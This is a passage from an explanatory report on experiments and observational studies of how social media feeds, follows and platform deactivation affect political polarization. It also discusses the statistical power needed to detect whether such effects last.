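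People can also add accounts to their follow lists. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, encouraged randomly chosen Facebook users to subscribe to liberal or conservative news outlets, whose posts could then appear in their feeds. The subscriptions substantially changed the political slant of the news sites people visited. Exposure to outlets from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's politics changed political opinions.

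That is the reverse of the result on X, where opinions changed but feelings about the parties did not. The difference may come from the kinds of accounts people added. On X, they tended to add conservative activists, and the users whose views changed were mostly Republicans and independents, who had more reason to agree with those activists. In Levy's experiment, participants added news organisations. A Democrat who regularly sees Fox News headlines may find them unpersuasive but still learn that Republicans have ordinary concerns and reasons for their views.

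The finding is also an exception, because changing the slant of a feed usually has little effect on people's feelings. People in Meta's like-minded experiment saw more posts from the other side too, but most of those posts were not political, while Levy's subscriptions supplied news. Levy's participants had also agreed to subscribe, which may have made them more willing to read what arrived.

Levy found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from outlets on the opposing political side than from outlets on their own, even when they had subscribed to both kinds. For example, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, liberals who subscribe to MSNBC's page see more of its posts than liberals who subscribe to Fox News's page see of Fox's.

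On a ranked feed, some follows carry an effect forward better than others. If someone follows a commentator who attacks the other party and likes or replies to the posts, the algorithm is likely to keep showing them. If the same person subscribes to an opposing newspaper but scrolls past its articles, predicted engagement falls and the articles rank lower, even though the subscription remains. The effect of a nudge toward the other side may therefore wear off, while posts from a new partisan follow stay prominent. Levy concludes that social media algorithms may increase polarization by limiting exposure to opposing news.

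### A new homepage and a year of surveys

The experiment of this kind with the longest follow-up changed people's web browsers more than their feeds. *The consequences of online partisan media*, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, describes this experiment, which involved 1,037 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers paid people to change their browser settings and the accounts they followed on social media so that they would see more news from either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost.

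University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust in mainstream* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a third of the participants to make Fox News their homepage for a month and another third to do the same with HuffPost. The rest changed nothing. The researchers also asked the first two groups to subscribe to the sites' affiliated newsletters. Software on participants' devices recorded their web visits, and the researchers surveyed them seven times between July 2018 and October 2019.

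The new habits outlasted the month, and many people evidently didn't change their homepage back, though doing so takes only a minute. In the first week, the Fox News group viewed three or four extra pages a day on the site, which took about two minutes. In the eighth week, it was still making 3.7 extra visits a day. The HuffPost group began with about one extra page a day, which took nearly 50 seconds, and was making 0.4 extra visits a day by the eighth week.

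Feelings toward the parties and candidates did not change much in either group. With about 345 people in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 SD or more, which is 6 degrees if the SD is 30. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might have lowered that threshold to about 4 degrees. The study would probably have missed an effect the size of the one Piccardi and colleagues found on X. Two extra minutes a day is also a modest treatment, but it was a sizeable increase in news for the Fox News group, since participants had previously spent less than 34 minutes a week on news sites.

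The HuffPost group's views on immigration did become more liberal over time, and both groups lost trust in the mainstream press. The fall in trust appeared within the first several weeks and was still detectable a year later, when an effect that halved every week would have vanished. Either the loss of trust was far more durable than the effects of one-off treatments, or some participants were still reading the partisan sites. The published browsing figures show that habits changed for at least eight weeks, which leaves both possibilities open.

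JungHwan Yang, one of the researchers, thinks lower trust could eventually increase polarization, because people who distrust mainstream reporting are less open to information that challenges them and may look for other sources. If so, a brief change in what people read would affect their feelings about the other party only after a long delay, through the sources they chose later. The surveys covered more than a year and found no major change of that kind, but the study could have missed an effect as large as 4 degrees, so it could also have missed the start of a gradual change.

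## Leaving social media, and trends over decades

Several research teams have paid randomly chosen users to deactivate Facebook for a few weeks and then asked them how they felt about their political opponents. These users gave up the ranked feed, but also friends' photographs, groups, advertisements and political arguments with relatives. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the whole platform, including ranking, and its parts may have opposite effects. If ranking makes people 1 degree colder toward the other party, and contact with old schoolfriends who vote for it makes them 1 degree warmer, leaving will not change how they feel about that party.

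### A few weeks without Facebook or Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to stay off the site for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. The experiment began with 2,897 people. Leaving Facebook reduced an overall index of political polarization, but the change was clearer in policy opinions than in partisan dislike. The distance between the two parties' supporters on policy issues shrank by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

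Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, repeated the test on a larger scale as part of the collaboration with Meta. They invited 10.6 million Facebook users and ended up with 19,857, fewer than one in 500, all of whom used the site for more than 15 minutes a day. A parallel experiment on Instagram had 15,585 participants. In each experiment, 27 percent of participants were offered $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20 percent of the group offered $150 used the platform, compared with about 90 percent of the control group.

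The researchers measured affective polarization by averaging three gaps between people's ratings of the two parties: how favourably they saw each party's supporters, how favourably they saw its candidates, and how smart they thought its people were. The average fell by 0.031 SD among those who left Facebook (95 percent interval −0.062 to 0.000) and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither result is significant after correction for the number of outcomes, but the two samples were recruited separately and gave almost the same estimate. Pooling them gives a reduction of 0.03 SD with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.05, so a small benefit is more likely than none. A reduction of that size would undo about a year and a half of the rise in affective polarization in the United States.

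Policy opinions did not converge this time. Across eight issues, including immigration, policing and mask requirements, Allcott and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. They suggest that people hear political argument from many sources during a presidential election, so losing one source mattered less than in 2018. The choice of issues may also explain the difference.

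People who left one platform still saw ranked feeds on others. Those who left Facebook spent about 10 more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, nearly a quarter of the 43 minutes that the control group spent on Facebook's app. Those who left Instagram replaced about half of their time there with other social apps. An experiment that removed all social media might find larger effects.

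The final survey also came slightly late. Meta restored the accounts on November 4, and participants answered between November 4 and 18, so some had been back for days. If the effect faded at the rate found in the megastudy, where 57 percent remained after a week, a person who answered a week after November 4 would have lost over 40 percent of it. Most of the treated group answered early, which limits this loss.

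Slow fading would matter more. If the weekly retention rate r is 0.9, the effect of leaving reaches only 41 percent of its eventual size after five weeks. The Facebook estimate would then imply an eventual reduction of about 0.08 SD. The largest reduction consistent with its interval would be 0.15 SD, equal to seven years of the American trend. Both figures are for one person who leaves while everyone else stays.

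### After people came back

Allcott and colleagues surveyed participants again between December 9 and 23 and found no significant difference in affective polarization. This follow-up is weak evidence about persistence because, with an r of 0.57, less than 0.002 SD of the original 0.03 SD effect would have remained after five weeks, which is far too little to measure.

Exposure had not fully returned to normal either. In the weeks after the payments ended, people who had left Facebook spent 23 percent less time there than the control group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15 percent less time on that app. The 2018 experiment also reduced later use of Facebook. As with changed follow lists, any lasting difference in feelings could therefore have come from continued lower use. To measure persistence alone, researchers would need people to resume their old use, and they can hardly make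 people do that.

### Where leaving made people colder

An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found the opposite effect. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues asked Facebook users to deactivate their accounts from July 7 to 14, 2019. That week includes the anniversary of the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, when people talk about the war more than usual. Regard for the country's other ethnic groups was 0.24 SD lower among the people who left Facebook (interval about −0.45 to −0.03), although the researchers had expected it to be higher.

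The treated group reported spending more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, those conversations may be more one-sided than a Facebook feed, which includes a few acquaintances from elsewhere. When Asimovic and colleagues divided participants by the ethnic mix of their towns, the harm appeared only in the more homogeneous towns. They had not planned this analysis, and each half of the sample was small.

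The main result also has a weakness, because many people withdrew after learning which group they were in. Only 60 percent of the treated group finished, compared with 75 percent of the control group. The researchers also excluded anyone who reactivated an account and ignored a warning. Those who finished were similar across the two groups on the characteristics the researchers measured, but people who would not give up Facebook during the week of the commemoration may have differed in ways they did not measure.

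Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, used the same design in Cyprus and found no clear overall effect. Among the participants from 2021, the effect of leaving Facebook was again worse for people whose offline contacts were more homogeneous. This gives the explanation some support, but the support is weak because the pattern appeared in only part of the sample.

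*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,246 Facebook users during the 2022 French presidential election. The researchers offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts until after the second round. Some also received messages urging them to check facts and stay civil. Five days after the election, those who had left Facebook and those who had not showed no overall difference in polarization, either between partisan groups or between social groups.

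The French experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, more than four times what the American experiment found in 2020. Compliance was also uncertain. In the middle survey, only 38 percent of those told simply to leave said they had not looked at their Facebook feed at all, although some may have thought the question was about their usual habits. The French result is therefore consistent with a small benefit like the American one.

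| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Feelings toward the other group | Policy opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US, 2018 | 2,897 | About a month | Gap smaller by 0.06 SD, not significant | Gap smaller by 0.10 SD |
| Facebook, US, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks (control group: 1) | Gap smaller by 0.03 SD, not significant | No significant change |
| Instagram, US, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks (control group: 1) | Gap smaller by 0.03 SD, not significant | No significant change |
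| Facebook, Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 353 finished | 1 week | Regard for other ethnic groups lower by 0.24 SD | – |
| Facebook, France, 2022 | 2,246 | Several weeks | No significant change | – |

The Bosnian row is on a different scale from the others. It shows how warmly people felt toward ethnic groups other than their own, and ethnicity is something people are born into.

Results from one country may be a poor guide to another. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) notes that in most countries people's interactions on social media are not mainly about politics, and that Americans regard social media as far more damaging than other populations do. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a planned two-week experiment in 23 countries with more than 8,000 people, following pilots with 894 people in three countries. The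 outcomes include attitudes between groups, and the researchers plan to test whether effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. The results could show whether Bosnia is an exception, but two weeks is too short to detect effects that take years.

WhatsApp is a useful comparison because, as *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* notes, information there travels through personal and group chats instead of a recommended feed. If leaving WhatsApp changed feelings as much as leaving Facebook does, ranking would be an unlikely cause of either change. In a study in Brazil, part of CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, researchers paid people to stop opening the videos, images and audio they received on WhatsApp before the 2022 election. Participants remembered seeing fewer false rumours, but their polarization did not change significantly. This could be because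 ranked feeds cause the polarization, or because every platform's effect over a few weeks is too small to detect.

### Age groups and countries

To study effects that build up over years, researchers have to give up random assignment and compare groups that already differ in their exposure to social media. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) compared age groups in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*. They built an index from eight measures of polarization in American surveys, some about feelings and others about policy or voting. People aged 18 to 39 used the internet and social media far more than people over 65, but the index grew more among the older group, as did seven of the eight measures.

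If the internet were the main cause, and nothing else affected the two groups differently, the young should have changed most. But older Americans watch more cable news, follow politics more closely and tend to be firmer partisans. The membership of an age group also changes. Someone who was 50 in 1996 was in the over-65 group by 2016, and any attitudes they had acquired in between were then counted in that group.

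Low use doesn't necessarily mean a small effect, either. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization somewhat more among people above the median age. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, Facebook had a stronger influence on each older user, which would partly offset their smaller number.

The same three economists studied only partisans' feelings in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), comparing twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarization rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five countries, and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden. Social media spread through all twelve, so its arrival alone cannot be enough to make partisans colder.

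However, differences between countries could hide an effect. American parties have sorted themselves by race, religion and region, and two parties divide people more neatly than six do. A single trend across four decades can also obscure the effect of social media, which arrived only in the last third of the period. Suppose a country's thermometer gap shrank by half a degree a year from 1980 to 2008, then grew by half a degree a year until 2020. The gap would still end 8 degrees smaller, and a straight line fitted to the whole period would slope downward.

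### When the internet arrived at different times

A cleaner comparison is possible where a technology reached some people earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017) used differences between American states' rules about laying cable along roads and other public land. Stricter rules made broadband more expensive to build. Using surveys from 2004 and 2008, the paper found that better access to broadband made partisans more hostile to the other side. Better access also led them to consume more partisan media, which is a likely reason for the hostility.

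This is the most direct evidence that the internet raised affective polarization in the United States. It depends on the assumption that the cable rules affected feelings only through broadband. A state friendly to telecom companies might also have had different politics or faster economic growth. Even if the assumption is true, the result mostly concerns websites, because few people got their political news from a ranked social feed in 2004 or 2008.

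*Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (Melnikov, 2021) compared postal areas before and after they gained fast mobile internet (3G). After 3G arrived, Democrats' political views became more liberal and Republicans' more conservative. The study measured political opinions, not warmth toward a party, and active social media users accounted for little of the divergence. Phone companies build first where customers are numerous and well-off, so areas with early coverage may already have been changing.

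*Facebook Causes Protests* (2019) tries to isolate the effect of a single platform by comparing places according to when Facebook became available in the languages people there speak. This approach is meant to avoid two problems that the paper names: places with more internet access differ economically from others, and political unrest can itself draw people onto social media. Language helps because residents do not choose when Facebook translates its website. However, Facebook may have translated it first for the populations that were already coming online fastest.

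Its outcome is protest, and people can protest against a government without disliking their neighbours who voted for it. *When Facebook Is the Internet* examines ethnic conflict in Myanmar, where most people go online through Facebook's phone app, and uses mobile coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. Despite a hate campaign on the platform, the study did not find that conflict was generally more frequent or more intense where people had access. The one exception was the Rohingya crisis, where the evidence of a link was only suggestive. Violence also depends on armies and local leaders, so neither result is much evidence of how warmly ordinary people feel toward another group.

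### Why these studies cannot isolate ranking

When broadband or Facebook reaches a town, messaging, groups, videos, advertisements and a share button arrive along with any ranking. People who gain access differ from people without it in all of these ways, and no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of ranking. To study ranking by comparing people with and without it, researchers would need a platform that introduced it to some users years later than others but was otherwise the same. Platforms have generally introduced ranking to all their users within a short time, as Instagram and Twitter did in 2016. A comparison of feelings before and after 2016 would also include the effects of the Trump–Clinton election.

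Feed experiments can isolate a cause, but they are short. Stray and colleagues changed only which posts appeared and left people's friends, subscriptions and phones alone, so they know what caused the difference they found, though their experiment ended after a few months. Deactivation experiments last only weeks, and they can't show which part of a platform caused an effect because they remove all of it at once.

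Combining the two kinds of evidence does not fill the gap. Suppose broadband made partisans 5 degrees colder over a decade and a new ranking makes them 1 degree warmer over three months. We could not conclude from this that better ranking could undo the damage in a little over a year, because the 5 degrees may have come entirely from partisan websites, and the new ranking may never warm partisans by more than 1 degree.

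### The argument from non-users

American polarization began to rise decades before Facebook existed, and it rose among people who hardly use social media, as defenders of the platforms often point out. Social media therefore can't be the only cause, and people can become more polarized without using it themselves, but it could still have contributed to the rise.

The early rise in polarization shows that other causes existed, but they might have weakened unnoticed after 2010 as platforms took their place. A jump in the trend when feeds arrived would be better evidence of their effect, but the American figures are ambiguous. Among people who spoke to an interviewer, ratings of the other party fell by about 0.45 degrees a year from 1978 to 2016 and by about 0.6 degrees a year from 2016 to 2024. This modest acceleration is based on three survey years and has many other possible explanations.

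The reply to the second observation is that social media can affect people who don't use it. A senator may learn that insults get shared and repeat them on television. Newspapers report fights on X. A heavy Facebook user may complain about Democrats to her husband, who has no account. A comparison between users and non-users misses these indirect effects, as simple algebra shows.

Let D be the direct effect of using social media and S the indirect effect on everyone, whether they use it or not. Suppose 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old are users, and that other causes add a degrees to the polarization of the young and b to that of the old:

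change among the young = a + 0.8D + S

change among the old = b + 0.2D + S

difference = (a − b) + 0.6D

S cancels out, so the difference between the two age groups would be the same whether S were 0 or 15 degrees. The comparison can help estimate D, but only if we know a − b. For example, if polarization grew by 3 degrees more among the old, and cable news and other causes had added 6 degrees more to the old than to the young, D would be 5 degrees.

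Deactivation experiments miss S for the same reason. People who leave social media and people who stay watch the same senators. Felton (2026) makes this objection to research on social media's harms more generally. In a typical trial, one person quits while her friends stay on, but critics worry about what happened when nearly all American teenagers joined. Studies of feelings toward a party probably have this problem at least as much, since national politicians and news media reach almost everyone.

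The reply is hard to test, though, and experiments' inability to measure S is no reason to assume it is large. Rathje and colleagues found that attacks on opponents spread further, which gives politicians a motive to make them. This finding doesn't show how much more often politicians attack as a result, or how much their attacks change someone who sees them only on the evening news. American politicians and talk radio hosts were already using insults well before 2010. S could even be negative if people who vent online are more pleasant in person.

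Comparisons between whole countries do include S, because politicians, newspapers and family conversations all affect a country's average polarization. The six countries where polarization fell are therefore harder for critics of social media to explain than the findings on older Americans. Social media cannot have had a large polarizing effect in all six, directly or indirectly, unless something else strongly reduced polarization or the decline came before the platforms did. It could still have had a large effect in the United States, where politicians compete for two mutually hostile audiences and always gain when the other side loses.

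## What a feed experiment can and cannot detect

Comparisons over decades cannot isolate the effect of ranking, so evidence about its lasting effects has to come mainly from experiments. Before running an experiment, researchers can calculate the smallest effect it would detect. Measuring the effect that remains after a feed returns to normal usually requires far more people than any independent experiment has recruited.

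### How many people it takes

For an experiment with two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people in each group who must answer the final survey:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²(1 − ρ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true effect in degrees, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and ρ is the correlation between people's ratings before and after the experiment. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of passing it.

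If σ is 25 and ρ is 0.8, detecting an effect of 2 degrees takes 15.68 × 625 × 0.36 / 4, or about 880 people per group. Without a survey before the experiment, it would take 2,450. The first survey helps because most of the differences between people's ratings existed before the experiment began. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* notes that subtracting people's first answers from their last ones improves precision only when the first answers strongly predict the last, as they do for feelings about a party.

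An extra survey may also make people drop out, but *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* finds that the gain in precision can outweigh a significant loss of participants. If people's answers to the first survey have a correlation of 0.8 with their later answers, the first survey would have to reduce the sample by 64 percent to cancel out the gain.

Judging by the confidence intervals that Piccardi and colleagues published for their ten-day experiment on X, the spread left after adjusting for people's first answers was about 12.5 degrees, compared with 15 (25 × √0.36) under the assumed values. The table gives the number of people needed per group for each spread, and the number to recruit if 60 percent drop out.

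| True effect | Final answers needed, assumed values | Recruits needed, assumed values | Final answers needed, values from X | Recruits needed, values from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 880 | 2,200 | 610 | 1,500 |
| 1 degree | 3,500 | 8,800 | 2,450 | 6,100 |
| 0.5 degrees | 14,100 | 35,300 | 9,800 | 24,500 |
| 0.2 degrees | 88,200 | 220,500 | 61,300 | 153,100 |

A dropout rate of 60 percent is realistic, since 60 percent of the main sample in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not answer the January survey. The bottom row is also realistic. If 57 percent of an effect remained after each week, as in the megastudy of civility treatments, an effect of 2 degrees would shrink to 0.2 degrees in four weeks.

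Piccardi and colleagues planned their sample using a pilot study with 70 participants. By the formula, about 300 people per group would have had a 95 percent chance of detecting a 2-degree difference only if the remaining spread had been about 7 degrees, but it was nearly twice that.

Stray and colleagues had later surveys from about 5,000 people, which let them reliably detect changes of at least about 2.2 degrees in the thermometer gap. The change they found was smaller, at 1.48 degrees. If they had restored everyone's old feed and repeated the survey four weeks later, 0.16 degrees would have remained at the megastudy's rate of fading. Reliably detecting that would have taken roughly a million people, about 200 times as many as they had.

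Surveying the same people several times is cheaper than finding new ones. In *The new must-read paper for field experimenters*, Blattman presents the case for repeated surveys when answers are noisy and change a lot between surveys, as business profits do. Feelings toward a party are steadier, so repeated surveys help less. If answers from any two surveys correlate at 0.8, using three final surveys close together instead of one reduces the required sample by 37 percent, and no number of final surveys could reduce it by more than 56 percent.

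### When a follow-up finds no significant effect

Suppose Piccardi and colleagues had surveyed their reduced-exposure trial again after a month and found a difference of 1.1 degrees, down from 2.11. With the same precision as before, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.9 to 3.1. The effect would no longer be statistically significant, but the interval would still include 2.11, so the result would be compatible with no fading at all.

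Researchers can test for fading directly by calculating how much each person's rating changed between the two surveys and comparing the average change in the treated and control groups. In this example, the treated group's advantage shrank by 1 degree. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for that change would run from a loss of 3 degrees to a gain of 1, so the experiment would not have established whether the effect faded or lasted.

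Showing that an effect has disappeared requires a different test. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a remaining effect would matter, say 0.5 degrees, and then show that the confidence interval excludes an effect of that size. This takes about as many people as detecting a remaining effect of 0.5 degrees would.

It is easier to establish that an effect has faded when it was large to begin with. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, video conversations about a perfect day had an effect equal to two decades of the increase in American affective polarization, or 12 degrees at 0.6 degrees a year. Only 478 people began a conversation. Even if all of them had answered again three months later, the study could not have reliably detected a remaining effect smaller than about 3 degrees, assuming their ratings varied as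 much as those in the experiment on X. Its failure to find a lasting effect is therefore good evidence that most of the warmth faded, but a quarter of it could have remained undetected.

Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, doubts that short treatments cause lasting change, arguing that they make certain considerations easier to recall for a while but don't alter people's long-standing dispositions. Keskintürk cites research in which most people's attitudes stay close to a personal baseline. A survey can test this idea long after the feed returns to normal, but not while the feed is still different, because the changed feed keeps bringing the same considerations to mind.

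Keskintürk's stronger claim, that experiments cannot change dispositions, goes beyond what that research shows. People may well keep the same attitudes when their surroundings stay the same, but that is little evidence of how a year of seeing different posts would affect them.

### Who is left at the end

Researchers usually check whether treated and control participants dropped out at the same rate. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the share who completed a later survey differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the groups. Similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group.

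A feed can appear to make users warmer toward the other party when its average effect is zero, even if dropout rates are identical in the treated and control groups. In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 people in each group, a new feed makes half of its users 4 degrees warmer and annoys the other half, who become 4 degrees colder. Each group loses 400 people by the final survey. The control group loses them at random, but the treated group loses 300 of the annoyed users and 100 of the others. The average effect among the 600 treated users who remain is (400 × 4 − 200 × 4) / 600, or about 1.3 degrees of warmth.

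Besides comparing rates, Piccardi and colleagues used answers from the first survey to test whether different kinds of people had left each group. They found no sign that this had happened. Such a test would reveal, for example, that strong partisans had left one group more often. It would miss the problem in the imaginary experiment if the two kinds of user gave the same answers in that survey and differed only in how they reacted to the feed.

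Rules for excluding participants can create the same bias. Piccardi and colleagues did not send the final survey to people who had loaded the feed fewer than ten times in ten days. If the new ranking led some people to stop using X, their feelings are missing from the results. Stray and colleagues excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week, but everyone had a normal feed during that week, so the new rankings could not have affected who stayed.

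When dropout rates differ between groups, researchers can calculate how much the difference might have biased the result. Gauthier and colleagues lost 22.7 percent of the people they told to switch feeds and 20.9 percent of those they told to keep the same feed. They used Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus from the group that kept more people, first by dropping the highest answers and then the lowest, and estimates the effect each time. The true effect for people who would have stayed in either group lies between the two estimates, as long as the treatment didn't make some people leave and others stay.

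The shifts in political opinion on X passed this check. A small effect on thermometer ratings might not, because removing the surplus can noticeably move the average. The surplus here is about 2.3 percent of the larger group, and if ratings are normally distributed with an SD of 25, removing that share from one end moves the average by about 1.4 degrees. When dropout rates are equal, the method removes nobody and gives a single estimate. That estimate would be wrong in the imaginary experiment, because the feed caused some people to drop out and others to stay.

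Even a fair comparison among the people who stayed in a study describes only those people. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 completed the last. People who keep an unfamiliar extension for five months to earn $10 may be more patient than those who delete it the same day, and patient people may respond differently to a calmer feed. Equal dropout rates in the treatment and control groups do not rule this out, because they do not show whether the people who stayed resemble those who left.

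Stray and colleagues report no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed. But the two groups can't have been entirely alike, because a score they built from participants' income, education, initial polarization and other characteristics clearly predicted who would answer a later survey. Completion also varied by the survey company that recruited participants. On X, 90 percent of the people recruited through one company finished the experiment, compared with 69 percent from another.

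### Noise, guesses and the choice of question

Some of the spread in thermometer ratings is noise. A person may answer 20 one day and 30 the next without any change in feeling. Random noise affects both groups alike, so it does not create a false effect, but it hides small real effects. Averaging the answers to several related questions reduces the noise.

Participants' guesses about a study's purpose bias its result only if they affect the two groups' answers differently. If everyone in the X study had suspected that it was about polarization and answered a little more generously, both groups' averages would have risen equally. The risk is greater when people in the treatment group know what has changed, as in the unfollowing experiments.

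The first survey may also change how people react to a feed. After answering questions about the other party, someone may notice hostile posts they would normally have skimmed, and so respond more strongly when those posts disappear. Researchers could test for this by not giving the first survey to a random part of each group, though their estimates would be less precise.

The sample size an experiment needs depends on whether it measures warmth toward the other party or the gap in warmth between the two parties. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap had an SD of 35 degrees, so detecting a change of a given number of degrees takes about twice as many people as it would with an SD of 25. The gap can still be the more sensitive measure if feelings toward both parties change. In the Challenge, it narrowed by 0.042 SD, while warmth toward the other party rose by only 0.025 SD. Warmth toward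 the other party would be the better measure for a feed that affects only those feelings, and recording both measures takes only one more question.

### Converting degrees into years

Researchers often express their results in years of polarization. They divide the effect by the average yearly change in American feelings. Piccardi and colleagues equate 2.11 degrees with three years, which implies a trend of 0.70 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues divide 1.48 degrees by about 0.6 and get two and a half years. The number of years depends heavily on the choice of trend:

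| Trend | Degrees a year | 1.48 degrees in years | 2.11 degrees in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Piccardi and colleagues | 0.70 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Used by Stray and colleagues | 0.60 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Tyler and Iyengar, 1980–2020, same survey method | 0.47 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The slowest trend makes the effects look largest, so correcting for the surveys' move online turns the same 2 degrees into more years.

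Converting degrees into years also makes the results look more exact than they are. The interval around the 2.11-degree estimate is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which at 0.70 degrees a year is equivalent to between about two months and almost six years. That rate may also not be the right one for this outcome, which was warmth toward the other side. It is close to the rate at which the gap between the parties grew, while out-party ratings alone fell by 0.60 degrees a year between 1978 and 2024.

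A more serious problem is that changing volunteers' ratings while their feeds are different doesn't reverse a decades-long trend across a whole population. Some of that trend comes from parties sorting by race and religion and from one generation replacing another. Three years' worth of change in one week would become thirty years' worth in ten weeks only if the effect accumulated without fading.

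The video conversations produced two decades' worth of change, but most of it had disappeared three months later. Converting an effect into years of change is useful for judging whether the effect is trivial, but not for estimating how long a society would take to recover.

### Effects on people outside the experiment

When researchers assign individual people to a new feed, indirect effects cancel out of the comparison, much as they do between users and non-users of social media. Here D is the effect of changing a person's own feed, and S is the additional effect on that person if everyone else's feed changed too. If the experiment changes a share p of all feeds, and S grows in proportion to p, then:

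effect on treated people = D + pS

effect on the control group = pS

difference = D

effect of changing every feed = D + S

A larger sample makes the estimate of D more precise and reveals nothing about S.

Stray and colleagues hope that S would help. They cite research in which less polarized users like and share less polarizing posts, and evidence that creators adapt to whatever an algorithm rewards. But creators can adapt without becoming kinder. Under Uprank Bridging, a campaign could learn to open each attack on its opponents with a moving story about a sick child. If Add News ran in every feed, its 95 outlets would gain a much larger audience and might change what they publish to keep it. The total effect D + S could be several times D, or close to zero.

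To capture part of S, researchers could assign whole communities to one feed or another, so that most of a person's friends had the same kind. This design requires more participants because members of a community resemble one another. With m participants in each community, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, where c is the share of the remaining variation that lies between communities. For 200 participants per community and a c of 0.01, the factor is about 3. Detecting 0.5 degrees would take about 29,000 final answers per group, spread over nearly 150 communities.

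Regions approximate communities reasonably well on Facebook, where many friends live near each other, but less well on X, where someone in Ohio may read mostly journalists in Washington. A senator with a national audience also has little reason to change tone when feeds change in only a few counties. Detecting that response would require a feed change across a whole country, or an experiment that changed how randomly chosen creators' posts rank for all their readers.

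### Partial exposure and changing conditions

Browser extensions don't alter feeds in phone apps. To join the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. If the effect is proportional to exposure, changing 30 percent of what a person sees produces 30 percent of the full effect, and detecting that smaller effect takes 11 times as many people. Dividing a measured effect by 0.3 doesn't reliably give the full effect, because the last hostile post removed may matter less than the first.

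Piccardi and colleagues restricted participants to X's website, sent them a reminder every evening, and displayed prompts to return to the "For You" tab. These measures made the experiment a stronger test of the ranking but made participants' use of the platform less natural.

Both experiments took place around the 2024 election. Campaign news can change the size of a feed's effect, but it does not create a false effect, because it reaches treated and control participants alike. A calmer feed might help more when politicians are attacking each other daily, or less because people hear the attacks elsewhere. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the rankings also started on different dates, so differences between their results could partly reflect events between early September and late October.

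Platforms can change their algorithms during an experiment without telling anyone, as Gauthier and colleagues note. Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 were one example. Researchers can detect many such changes if they keep recording what the control group sees. Piccardi and colleagues published the daily share of flagged posts in every group's feed, so a sudden change by X would be visible. Gauthier and colleagues saved feeds only at the beginning and end of their seven-week experiment, so they could have missed a temporary change.

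The researchers' own algorithms can also change. Diverse Approval's developers raised its minimum share of political and social posts from 15 to 20 percent on October 12, lowered it again nine days later, and began to filter out local politics in mid-November. The program that classified new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed around January 12, during the final survey, and the ranking then served posts more than three days old. The estimates for these two rankings are therefore averages over several versions.

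### A design that could detect lasting change

To measure persistence, researchers would have to change feeds for a long time, restore them for some people and not for others, and keep surveying everyone. One version would use four randomly assigned groups:

| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old feed | Old feed | Old feed |
| B | New feed | Old feed | Old feed |
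| C | New feed | New feed | Old feed |
| D | New feed | New feed | New feed |

At the end of month 6, comparing groups C and D with group A measures the sustained effect. Comparing B with A measures the effect that remains three months after the new feed ends, and comparing B with C and D tests directly whether the effect has faded. Everyone answers on the same dates, so news events affect all four groups. By month 9, group C will also have spent three months back on the old feed, after twice as much exposure to the new one as B had. If C has kept a larger share of its effect than B had in month 6, longer exposure may make the effect more durable, though some doubt would remain because the two groups' results come from different months.

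Within groups B and C, researchers could withdraw the new feed from each person on a randomly chosen date over several weeks. A single survey would then reach people who had lost the feed one, two, four or eight weeks earlier. Comparing their answers would show how the effect fades, including whether it drops quickly at first and then levels off.

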